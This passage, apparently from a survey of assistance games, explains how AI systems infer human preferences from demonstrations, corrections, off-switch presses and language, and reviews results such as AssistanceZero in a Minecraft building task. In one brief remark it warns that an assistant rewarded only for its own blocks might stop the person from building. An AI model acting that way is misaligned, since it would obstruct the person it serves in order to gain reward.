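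In the remaining example, the robot doesn't need to ask any questions. It is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees Alice collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. With standard IRL, the robot would learn from a complete demonstration, often one in which Alice steers the robot herself, and help only on a later occasion. Here it learns from the beginning of the task and helps with the rest. To do this, it needs enough prior knowledge of kitchens and people to guess correctly what she is making from a few eggs and a bag of flour.

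None of these benefits requires Alice to teach. In Shah's account, she is part of the robot's environment and behaves in a way that depends on θ, much like the user in Fern and colleagues' earlier model. She could be a literal human throughout, collecting flour because she needs it. The case for assistance therefore has two parts, which can succeed or fail separately. It may help to plan and learn at the same time, and it may help to expect deliberate teaching.

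### Evidence for learning on the job, and its price

Shah and colleagues compare ideal agents. Shah says they asked mathematically whether optimal behaviour would be what people want, and set aside how to build such an agent. De Peuter and Kaski built a working system on a similar idea in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022). Their assistant gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?" while the person makes the decisions. It has never seen her solve the problem, so it has to learn her reward function and any biases in how she decides from her reactions to the advice.

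Their simulated person first thinks of an action on her own, then decides whether to switch to the suggested one. The comparison formula gives the probability that she switches, using the long-run value she sees in each action instead of the rewards. She makes this comparison during the task, and a good suggestion both reveals what she values and improves her day trip or her stock of goods, depending on the test problem. The assistant plans for both effects, since it learns more about which kind of person it is dealing with when different kinds would react differently to a suggestion.

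In simulation, the advised agents earned significantly more reward than agents whose assistants first elicited a reward function and then took over. De Peuter and Kaski point out that a machine that takes over must be more cautious when it is unsure, because no one will stop it from making a bad decision, whereas a person can ignore bad advice. The comparison therefore changes both when the machine learns and who makes the final decision. A hybrid that could also act for itself did even better, but without some of the safety guarantees, which suggests that the gain did not come only from leaving the decisions to the person.

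Some evidence also comes from physical robots. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025) presents a method for robots to learn as they work while trying to minimize the user's effort. It reduced the total cost of interactions by 12–20% compared with the best competing method in simulated manipulation tasks, and by 23% in experiments with a real conveyor.

The main drawback Shah conceded was the amount of computation required. An optimal assistant has to solve a POMDP, which means keeping a probability for every reward function that Alice might have and updating all of them as it watches her. He still thought that AI systems should reason this way, but he did not plan to work on the algorithms himself.

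### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Both designs need a rule for turning what a person does into evidence about θ. Jeon and colleagues' *reward-rational choice* extends the Boltzmann rule from demonstrations and comparisons to almost any signal a person gives. The modeller has to answer two questions. What could she have done instead? And what robot behaviour does each of those options stand for? Jeon and colleagues call the answer to the second question the *grounding*, written ψ. If C is the set of options and ξ a course of robot behaviour, then

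$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

| Feedback | What she could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two behaviours shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour she could have shown | Itself |
| Correction, such as a push on the arm | Any other push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
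| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any other instruction | Every behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Written reward function | Any other function the designer might have written | What the robot does with that function in its training settings |
| Praise or scolding | One or the other | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

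The entry for scolding is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine according to how well it did compared with what they expected. People may praise a clumsy robot for a mediocre performance, and a robot that treated the praise as an absolute score would overrate what it had done.

Switching off is the least obvious case, because pressing a button doesn't look like a statement about preferences. Suppose that the robot is carrying a full coffee pot across a rug. Finishing the trip is worth 1 if she doesn't care about the rug and −2 if she does, and standing still is worth 0. At β = 1, a person who doesn't care would press the button with probability 0.27 and one who does would press it with probability 0.88. If the machine starts at 50/50, the button raises its belief that she cares about the rug to 0.77. It has learned something that it can use in other rooms. (How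 an uncertain machine should respond to an off switch is a separate question, which comes up later.)

People can reveal their preferences without intending to. Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they "leak". Shoes placed neatly side by side at the front door suggest that someone wants them that way. A robot that sees a spotless carpet next to a worn path can infer that people have avoided the carpet, even though it never saw them do so.

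If she can push the arm, speak or press the button, her choice between these is informative too. If the rug had been the only problem, she could have nudged the pot around it, so stopping the robot altogether suggests that something else was wrong, perhaps a leak. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the *meta-choice* and model it with the same rule.

They combine several signals by multiplying the probabilities. They illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against keeping suitable distances from a person and a table, with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. The designer starts with a reward function that works in two training settings, but many other weights fit equally well and would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. After one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining weights produce the correct behaviour in those two settings and in two new ones. The example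 shows how the signals can be combined, but it isn't a test with users.

Multiplying the signals' likelihoods is correct only if each signal is independent of the others once θ is known. That is reasonable for a literal human, but a teacher who has just shown the machine that she wants the rug left alone will choose her next signal to convey something new, so that signal depends on the earlier ones.

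The modeller also has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the machine to infer the wrong reward. For example, if Alice was in the garden while the robot crossed the rug, she didn't choose to let it cross.

### Why she said "cheap"

In this scheme, a demonstrator is literal, meaning that she chooses a path for how good it is as a path, without considering what the machine might learn from it. An instruction has no reward of its own, only the reward of what the robot does after hearing it, so a person choosing her words has to consider how the robot will interpret them.

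Suppose a woman wants to get home and can take the bus (cheap but slow), a bicycle (cheap and quick) or a taxi (quick but expensive). The machine assigns equal probability to each being the one she wants. She can say only one word. "Cheap" fits the bus and the bicycle, and "quick" fits the bicycle and the taxi.

She says "cheap". A literal listener, which checks only what the word fits, gives the bus and the bicycle a probability of ½ each. A listener that asks why she said "cheap" considers what each kind of person would have said. If she wanted the bus, only "cheap" would do. If she wanted the bicycle, both words would work equally well, so she would have said "cheap" half the time. Therefore

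$$P(\text{bus} \mid \text{``cheap''}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

Jeon and colleagues' formula gives the same answer for a very reliable speaker. Suppose the right ride is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each word is grounded in the literal listener's random pick among the rides that fit. For someone who wants the bus, "cheap" is then worth ½ and "quick" 0. At β = 3, she says "cheap" 82% of the time, while someone who wants the bicycle says it 50% of the time and someone who wants the taxi says it by mistake 18% of the time. After hearing "cheap", the listener's belief in the bus is therefore only 0.55, and it approaches ⅔ as β grows. Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model, the source of the earlier example with the word "blue".

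A literal listener is simpler than the literal machine in the block game, which accounted for the other move a literal human might have made. That machine would also have reached ⅔ after a block at the side if it had begun with equal starting probabilities.

If the machine has to act on the one word, a literal listener finds the right ride half the time. A listener that always picks the likeliest ride is right two times out of three, but people who want the bicycle never get it. Asking a follow-up question would get everyone the right ride. Even after subtracting 0.1 for asking, the average payoff is 0.9 instead of ⅔, so an assistant should ask.

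The grounding introduced teaching. Each word stood for what a simpler listener would do after hearing it, so the speaker chose her word for its effect. The entry for written reward functions works the same way, since the designer chooses a function for the behaviour it will produce. A modeller could also treat demonstrations like this. If each path stood for what a literal machine would do after seeing it, the person in the formula would become a teacher and the machine using the formula would become pragmatic. Jeon and colleagues keep the simpler grounding for demonstrations.

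### When the teacher chooses the comparisons

In an ordinary comparison, the machine or its designers choose the two options and the person can only pick one. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), released in August 2026 ahead of next year's conference, the person chooses the pair, showing the machine two arrangements and saying which is better.

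She has an advantage because she already knows the answer. If a machine expects one answer with probability m and the other with probability 1 − m, it will gain on average

$$H(m) = -m \log_2 m - (1 - m)\log_2(1 - m)$$

bits from asking. This is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the answers are equally likely. Say that a machine wants to know the most sugar a woman will accept in her coffee, from 0 to 15 grams. There are 16 possible limits, so it needs four yes-or-no questions. She can settle the matter with two examples: 7 grams is fine, and 8 is too sweet. On a finer scale the machine would need more questions, but she would still need only two examples.

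The reward function of Mirenzi and Admoni's machine is a weighted sum of features. Each ordered pair rules out the weights that would reverse its order. A pair that eliminates half of the remaining possible weights provides one bit of information, and one that eliminates three quarters provides two. The teacher picks the pair that eliminates the most weights while keeping the true ones.

To do so, she has to know what the machine still considers possible. The human in an assistance game has seen everything the machine has, but the members of a family that shares a robot have not. In Mirenzi and Admoni's example, one person teaches the robot on Monday where the cutlery goes, and another teaches it on Thursday where the mug goes. The first person then teaches it about the mug again. Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between the teacher's picture of the machine and its actual belief *teacher-model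 drift*, which they measure in bits. Under idealised conditions, if a pair would remove b_T bits from the teacher's picture and the drift is D bits, the machine gains at least b_T − D bits.

The proposed remedy is for the machine to first show the teacher an *understanding statement*, an ordered pair that tells her what it has already learned. A simple version summarises the machine's average belief. The other version uses second-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what someone else believes about you. The machine models the teacher's beliefs about it and picks the true statement that corrects the most errors in them. In a two-dimensional illustration with 2 bits of drift, the summary corrects 0.68 bits and the targeted statement corrects all 2.

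They simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with between 10 and 30 features. The number of rounds needed for the machine's weights to come close to the true ones (an average alignment of 0.8, where 1 is perfect) grew in proportion to the number of features:

| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The machine | about 1.6 |
| Teachers who always knew the machine's belief | about 0.8 |
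| Teachers who heard nothing from the machine | about 1.1 |
| Teachers who heard targeted statements | about 0.95 |

With 20 features, that is 32 rounds if the machine asks and 16 if fully informed teachers choose. Summaries of the average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

Mirenzi and Admoni then tested the statements on 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants could see the correct arrangement and took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final belief was closer to the truth with targeted statements than with none or with summaries, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences within participants). The co-teacher's lessons also contributed to that result. During the participants' own turns, the robot's belief improved more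 with targeted statements than with none, but not detectably more than with summaries.

Participants also completed two blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse those blocks. So the claim that a teacher needs half as many rounds depends on simulated teachers who choose almost ideally. The study leaves open whether ordinary people choose better pairs than a good algorithm.

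The robot has a teacher, but it interprets her literally. It uses the order of the two arrangements and ignores why she chose that pair. In the sugar example, suppose she says only that 12 grams is too sweet. This robot would conclude that her limit is between 0 and 11. A pragmatic robot would reason that a helpful teacher with a limit of 5 would have said that 6 was too sweet, and conclude that her limit is 11. That conclusion is much stronger, but it could be wrong if she just happened to have a 12-gram cup in front of her.

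### Raters, and models that ask

The standard reward model in RLHF doesn't account for deliberate teaching, because the comparison formula depends only on the scores of the two replies. A rater might reject the slightly better reply because it opens with flattery and she doesn't want the model to get into the habit. Under the formula, her choice can only be a mistake or evidence that the other reply was better. Mirenzi and Admoni count RLHF among the methods in which the human has no say over what the machine learns next. Fisac and colleagues' robot and the student robot in Malik and colleagues' pilot study do expect informative behaviour, but they learn from watching someone cook from a short list of recipes, not from ratings.

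A rater also has less reason to teach than the person in an assistance game. She is usually paid to judge answers meant for other people, and she is one of many raters, so she gains little if the system becomes more helpful later.

The two-stage design can also discourage a language model from asking about preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that approval of single outputs tends not to reflect what those outputs lead to, and most of a question's value comes later. Suppose that 60% of raters like coffee and 40% like tea, and that the reward model doesn't know who likes what. One reply brings coffee at once. The other asks which drink the person wants and then brings it, which is worth 0.9 to everyone. Bringing coffee at once is worth only 0.6 on average, so asking is better. But coffee lovers slightly prefer to get coffee at once, so if raters never make mistakes, that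 reply wins 60% of the votes and the reward model scores it higher.

Noise in the ratings changes the result. At β = 1, coffee lovers choose the guess only 52% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while tea lovers choose the question 71% of the time, so the question wins with 57% of the votes. Whether a model trained on such ratings learns to ask can therefore depend on how reliably raters act on small differences. An assistant that maximised expected reward would ask in either case, because the expected reward is 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for guessing.

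## Agreeing on a joint strategy and computing it

An assistant that maximises expected reward has to interpret what a person does. An optimal joint strategy helps it do this only if the person follows her part of it. A designer can program the machine to follow its part, but the person has to follow hers without having seen the strategy. The designer also has to compute the strategy, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible goals grows.

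### Two buttons and two codes

Suppose a person wants a blue object half the time and a red one the other half. She presses a blue or a red button, and the machine, which can't observe what she wants, hands her an object. The right object earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. She could always press the button that matches the object she wants, or always press the other one. Either code earns the full reward if the machine uses it too, but if they use different codes, she gets the wrong object every time.

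Both codes are optimal, so a computer that solves this game may return either. With three buttons and three objects there are six codes, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. If the person and the machine each pick one of the ten-button codes at random, she gets the right object a tenth of the time, the same as if the machine ignored the buttons.

The two players can also get stuck with a poor pair of strategies. Suppose that she always presses the blue button, whatever she wants, and the machine always hands over the blue object, whatever she presses. She gets the object she wants half the time. She can't improve on this alone, because the machine ignores the buttons. The machine can't either, because her presses carry no information about what she wants. The two strategies are best responses to each other, yet they earn only half of the possible reward.

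Most people would press the blue button for the blue object. Game theorists call a solution like this a *focal point*. Both codes earn the same rewards, but this one stands out to both players, and each can expect the other to notice it. A program that works only from the rewards can't find the focal point, so the designer has to add it, for example by having the machine prefer matching colours when two codes are equally good. If one button were round and the other square, no pairing would stand out.

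Starting from a literal human, as Lazarski and Fisac do in their ladder of imagined players, is a more general way to choose a code. It doesn't help if the buttons only send signals and the human has no habits, because a literal human then presses at random, the literal machine learns nothing from her, and the imagined teacher has no reason to prefer either button. But a slight habit is enough. Suppose a literal human presses the matching button 55% of the time. A machine that always picks the likelier object will hand over the one that matches the button. A teacher who foresees this will always press the matching button, and a machine that expects such a teacher will always be right. One round of reasoning therefore turns a slight habit into a perfect code, provided that the machine is right about which button people tend to press for each object.

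### Learning a code through repeated play

If no code stands out, the players can try to develop one through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove how well a human and a machine can do this over T rounds.

Each round is a small assistance game. The human sees what she wants this time, θ_t, and acts. The machine sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her wants can change from round to round, so the machine's main task is to learn what her actions mean rather than what she likes. This is easier in one way than the original assistance game, because the machine sees the reward at the end of each round. If she presses a button, the machine hands over the blue object and the reward is 0, the machine can tell that this was the wrong response to that button.

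Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

$$\text{regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi^H, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over the same rounds. The second is what the players actually earned. α is the share of the best result that they aim for. If the best pair would have earned 100 points over 100 rounds and the players earned 80, the regret is 20 for α = 1. For α = 0.63, the target is 63 points, so the players beat it and the regret is −17.

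The guarantee is for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If both players run the paper's algorithms, their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so any average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks towards zero. Without a shared code, the regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players agree on a certain code beforehand, it grows at most in proportion to √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

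The 63% guarantee is modest in the two-button example, where a machine that ignores the buttons already earns half of the best possible reward. It looks much better with ten equally likely objects, where such a machine would earn only a tenth.

The guarantee is also uninformative until a very large number of rounds have passed. The full formulas include the number of actions and some unstated constants. With two actions for each player and constants of 1, the slower bound is weaker than the obvious limit that nobody can earn less than 0 until about 260 million rounds have passed, and the faster bound until about 2 million. Real learning would probably be much quicker, because the bounds allow for the worst possible sequence of wants, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the dependence on the number of actions is too pessimistic. They ran no experiments, so how much quicker is unknown.

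### What the human would have to do

The guarantee holds only if the human runs her half of the algorithm. Before every round, she has to use the list of everything she has wanted so far to compute a complete plan for both players. The plan specifies what she will do for each thing she might want and how the machine should respond to each of her actions. She needs to know the reward for every combination of want, action and response, and she has to use random numbers in a prescribed way. She then plays her part of the plan, even if the machine hasn't yet learned it. The plan changes only rarely, with the number of changes over T rounds growing roughly as √T.

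Because she rarely changes her plan, the machine has time to catch up. For each of her actions, it keeps a separate record of which responses have paid off, and it uses a standard learning method that can recover after a change. It needs no knowledge of the game beyond its own actions and the rewards it sees. The players therefore don't need to agree on a code in advance, but they do need to agree that she will stay predictable and the machine will adapt to her. In the earlier models, the teachers instead kept track of what the machine believed and adjusted their actions to it. A real person might well try something else as soon as the machine misunderstands her, and the machine would then have to start again.

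The faster rate comes from letting her announce each change. Before the first round, the two players agree on a random sequence of actions that means "new plan" and a code for each strategy the machine could follow. With two actions each and 1,000 rounds, the announcement takes 20 rounds and the new strategy another two. In the kitchen, she would make coffee and tea in the agreed 20-day pattern, whatever she felt like drinking, then use two more days to signal the new strategy. The chance that the pattern ever turns up by accident is at most 1 in 1,000. Because of the announcement, the machine doesn't have to relearn her actions by trial and error. But the method requires an agreement in advance, which a person who has just met the machine doesn't have. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach the √T rate without one.

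They also assume that her wants don't depend on what happens in the game. If an opponent could watch the play and choose her next want accordingly, the players' average score would stay below that of the best code, however long they played. With three possible wants and two signals, the gap would be at least a sixth of a point per round. The players choose their random moves separately, so in every round there is some want that they would get wrong at least half the time, and the opponent picks that one. People's wants do depend on what they have just had (after three coffees she may want water), but they rarely change in the way that is worst for the players.

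### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The 63% limit is computational, and it would remain even if the two players could plan together. The machine's strategy in one round is a list of responses, one for each of the person's possible actions. Once she knows the list, she picks the action whose response suits her best. Finding a good joint strategy is therefore like writing a short menu for people with different tastes.

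Suppose she has two signals, so the machine can offer two breakfasts, and there are six equally likely tastes. Breakfast A suits tastes 1, 2 and 3, breakfast B suits 4, 5 and 6, and breakfast C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. A planner who adds one breakfast at a time starts with C, which suits the most tastes, and then adds A or B to reach five of the six. The best menu is A and B, which covers all six.

The planner could try every pair of breakfasts if there were only two signals, but with 20 signals and 100 breakfasts there are more than 10²⁰ menus. Adding a breakfast helps less when more are already on the menu, a property called submodularity, and fast methods for problems of this kind can guarantee 63% of the best result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use one that first lets the machine mix responses in fractional amounts, which makes the problem easy, and then rounds the answer to a real strategy.

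Choosing a menu to suit as many people as possible is the *maximum coverage problem*. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method can do it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with a better guarantee for repeated assistance games could also be used to solve Feige's hard problems efficiently, using random numbers, which few computer scientists believe is possible. This result concerns the hardest cases. Many ordinary games may allow more than 63%, and in small games a computer can find the best pair of strategies.

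### Working out her reply instead of searching for it

Games that last several steps are harder still. In the POMDP reduction, the number of choices the coordinator has at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ, because a decision rule must specify an action for each value.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor by calculating the human's best action for each θ separately. This works because the human knows θ and each machine plan specifies how the machine will respond to her actions. With ten values of θ and five actions on each side, the algorithm evaluates 50 actions for each machine plan instead of almost ten million rules.

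The morning with the pot of tea is small enough to do by hand. As before, the machine will serve one more drink tomorrow, which counts as much as today's, and the coffee lover would lose 0.2 by making coffee today. The machine has four possible plans:

| Machine's plan for tomorrow | Coffee lover's best action today | Tea lover's best action today | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve what she makes today | Make coffee (total 0.8) | Pour tea (total 2) | 1.4 |
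| Serve the other drink | Pour tea (total 1) | Pour tea (total 1) | 1 |
| Always serve coffee | Pour tea (total 1) | Pour tea (total 1) | 1 |
| Always serve tea | Pour tea (total 0) | Pour tea (total 2) | 1 |

The machine should choose the plan in the top row, in which the coffee lover teaches. The algorithm never has to evaluate a rule such as "make coffee if you are a tea lover".

In longer games, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. A machine plan σ consists of an action a^R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each action she might take. The value of the plan in state s, if her preferences are θ, is

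$$V_\sigma(s, \theta) = r_\theta(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, V_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta)$$

A Bellman update computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Malik and colleagues modify it by taking a maximum over the human's action, a^H, so that the update includes her best reply, and they prove that the resulting strategy is still optimal. Once the machine's responses are fixed, what she would do if she preferred tea doesn't affect the reward she would get if she preferred coffee, so the best rule is to choose the best action for each type.

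The same step works for a person who makes mistakes, except that the maximum becomes an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. Malik and colleagues require only that these probabilities depend on the values of her actions, as they do under the Boltzmann rule.

They timed both versions on a cooking game with two ingredients. On each turn, each player could prepare one ingredient or do nothing.

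| Possible recipes | Combinations per step in the original reduction | Original method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times as fast. With a third ingredient added, the modified method took five seconds, while the original hadn't finished after two hours. Extra ingredients slow both methods much more than extra recipes do, since each plan needs a follow-up for every action the human might take. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the same change into approximate planning methods. One of these found the best possible result with seven ingredients within an hour, while the version without the change earned no reward with five.

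### A signal that needs no agreement

A faster method still returns only one of the optimal pairs, and the person may be using another. The sandwich and soup game shows how much this can matter. Making tomatoes for soup and waiting for a sandwich, as in the solution that Malik and colleagues report, isn't the only code that always produces the right meal. If she can see the robot's second move before she makes her own, there are three:

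| If she wants soup | If she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|
| Makes tomatoes | Waits |
| Makes tomatoes | Makes bread |
| Makes bread | Waits |

Bread means "sandwich" in the second code and "soup" in the third. If she uses one code and the robot expects the other, they can ruin the meal.

Tomatoes and waiting are safer because each rules out one of the meals. A sandwich has no tomatoes in it, so once she has prepared some, only soup is possible. Soup needs three more portions after the robot has prepared the meat, but if she waits, there are only two moves left, so only a sandwich is possible. A robot that checks which meals it can still complete will understand her even if it expected a different code. Waiting, though it looks strange, is therefore a better signal than bread when she and the robot have agreed on nothing. The buttons had no such advantage, because pressing one left both objects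 available.

### Ten to the power of 400 houses

The modified update still has to consider every possible θ, which is feasible for six recipes but not for most things people want. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten kinds of block, including air. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't, so θ is the whole blueprint. The pair earns a point for placing a correct block or removing a wrong one, and loses a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games.

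No computer can store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the assistant uses a neural network to estimate how likely each kind of block is at each position in the grid, which takes 11,000 numbers. Laidlaw and colleagues also gave up searching for a joint strategy. They first chose a model of the human, then trained the assistant to be a best response to it. This makes the human part of the environment, as in the older model by Fern and colleagues.

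Even this was too hard for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a strategy by trial and error. The assistant didn't know the blueprint, so at first it placed many wrong blocks and lost points, and it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both what the house looked like and how to act on that knowledge from the same noisy score. They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

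The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It is based on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can simulate moves because it has the rules of the game. An assistant helping a human build a house doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts those, and the search uses the predictions in place of rules. During training, the assistant plays many simulated games, and the algorithm corrects the network's predictions using the human's actual moves and the true blueprint. Training therefore needs a large set of realistic goals with known answers, which is easier to get for houses than for most human preferences.

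Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training, with a simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search during the test, so the search matters mainly for training.

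### Does the human model teach?

An assistant trained this way expects to be taught only if the human model teaches. In the formal set-up, the model's actions depend on the state of the building and the blueprint, but not on what the assistant has learned. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal human needs only the state and the blueprint, but the optimal human in that paper also takes the machine's belief into account. A teacher needs to do this to know when the machine has understood and she can stop explaining.

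The models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained are less restricted because they can take the history of the game into account. The team compared eight models. Two simply maximised reward, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant. The last three models combined imitation with a look-ahead search, a method called piKL, to find moves that are both human-like and good for the score.

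The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted people's moves poorly. The best imitators predicted people well but finished only 71% of the house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for the human subjects. The piKL model trained on all the recordings reached 91% and predicted people almost as well as the imitators. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

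A model based on recordings can pick up teaching if the people in them taught, but there is little sign that they did. The imitator trained only on people building alone had an average error (cross-entropy) of 2.11 when predicting people building alone and 2.15 when predicting people with a helper. The imitator trained on the sessions with a helper did only slightly better on those sessions, at 2.06. These averages could hide a few informative moves, and nine sessions of each kind is a small sample, but the results suggest that people built in much the same way whether or not someone was trying to work out what they wanted.

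Laidlaw and colleagues say that the finished assistant understands pragmatic communication and learns from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the others. This is useful, but even a literal human would have broken that block, because it was in the wrong place. The results are therefore good evidence that an assistant can learn and help at the same time in a large task, but they provide little evidence about deliberate teaching.

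### Tests against other assistants and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by methods like those behind today's AI products. The first learned to predict a builder's next moves from 10,000 simulated sessions and made a move itself when it was confident, much as an autocomplete tool does for code. They created the second by training the first further to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings, which is called supervised fine-tuning. With the piKL model as the human, the first assistant reduced the number of building actions from 245 to 240 and the second to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

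The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions with a helper to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train an assistant with full RLHF, partly because a rater would struggle to judge whether a single move, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The experiment therefore can't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. Nobody had given them a strategy to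 follow, so the assistant's part of the joint strategy was useful even to people who had never seen the human part.

Treating the person as part of the environment has since worked for coaching a physical skill too. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach for drone racing in a simulator. The coach shares the controls with a learner. Its reward depends on how well she would fly without help, whereas she wants to fly well now, so this isn't an assistance game. PPO was enough to train the coach, which had access to the simulated learner's true skill level during training. In a study with 33 people, learners with this coach cut their lap times by an average of 27.9% after 40 minutes of training, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

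Laidlaw and colleagues only propose an assistance game for language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task a user might have. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would learn what to expect from people only as well as a language model can imitate them.

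## When the machine is wrong about the human

An assistant with an imperfect model of people will misread some of them. It may mistake a literal human for a teaching one, or the reverse. It may also be wrong about how reliable the person is, which options she had or what she could want.

### Four pairings in the block game

The block game shows how many points can be lost when the machine confuses the two kinds of human. The human puts the third block at the side or on top, and the machine adds the last one. Each pair of players below earns 2 points for building the shape the human wants and 0 for the other. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape and the rest want the L, that the machine starts with these probabilities, and that nobody makes mistakes.

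As before, everyone who wants the wide shape puts her block at the side. When the goal is the L, a literal human picks the side or the top at random, and a teaching human picks the top. The literal machine completes the L wherever she puts her block, and the pragmatic machine always puts the last block at the side.

| Human | Machine | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L | Average |
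|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2 |

Lazarski and Fisac published the rewards of this game but not these averages, which are a new calculation from them.

A literal machine paired with a teacher misses the extra information she could have given it, but it does no worse than it would with a literal human. A pragmatic machine does harm when paired with a literal human, because half of the people who want the L put their block at the side for no particular reason, and the machine infers that they want the other shape.

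### A ranking for every game with a shared reward

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come out in this order in any game where both players have the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be what a human and a machine earn together, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal players, H₁ for the teaching human and R₁ for the pragmatic machine. From worst to best, the order is

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

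The theorem assumes that each machine is a best response to the human it expects. The teaching human only has to do at least as well with the literal machine as a literal human would, so the theorem allows for quite clumsy teachers, including ones who aren't a best response to any machine. The payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the machine's guess about θ.

Each inequality takes one step to prove. R₀ is the best response to the literal human, so R₁ can't do better with her. By assumption, the teaching human does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does. R₁ is the best response to the teaching human, so R₀ can't do better with her.

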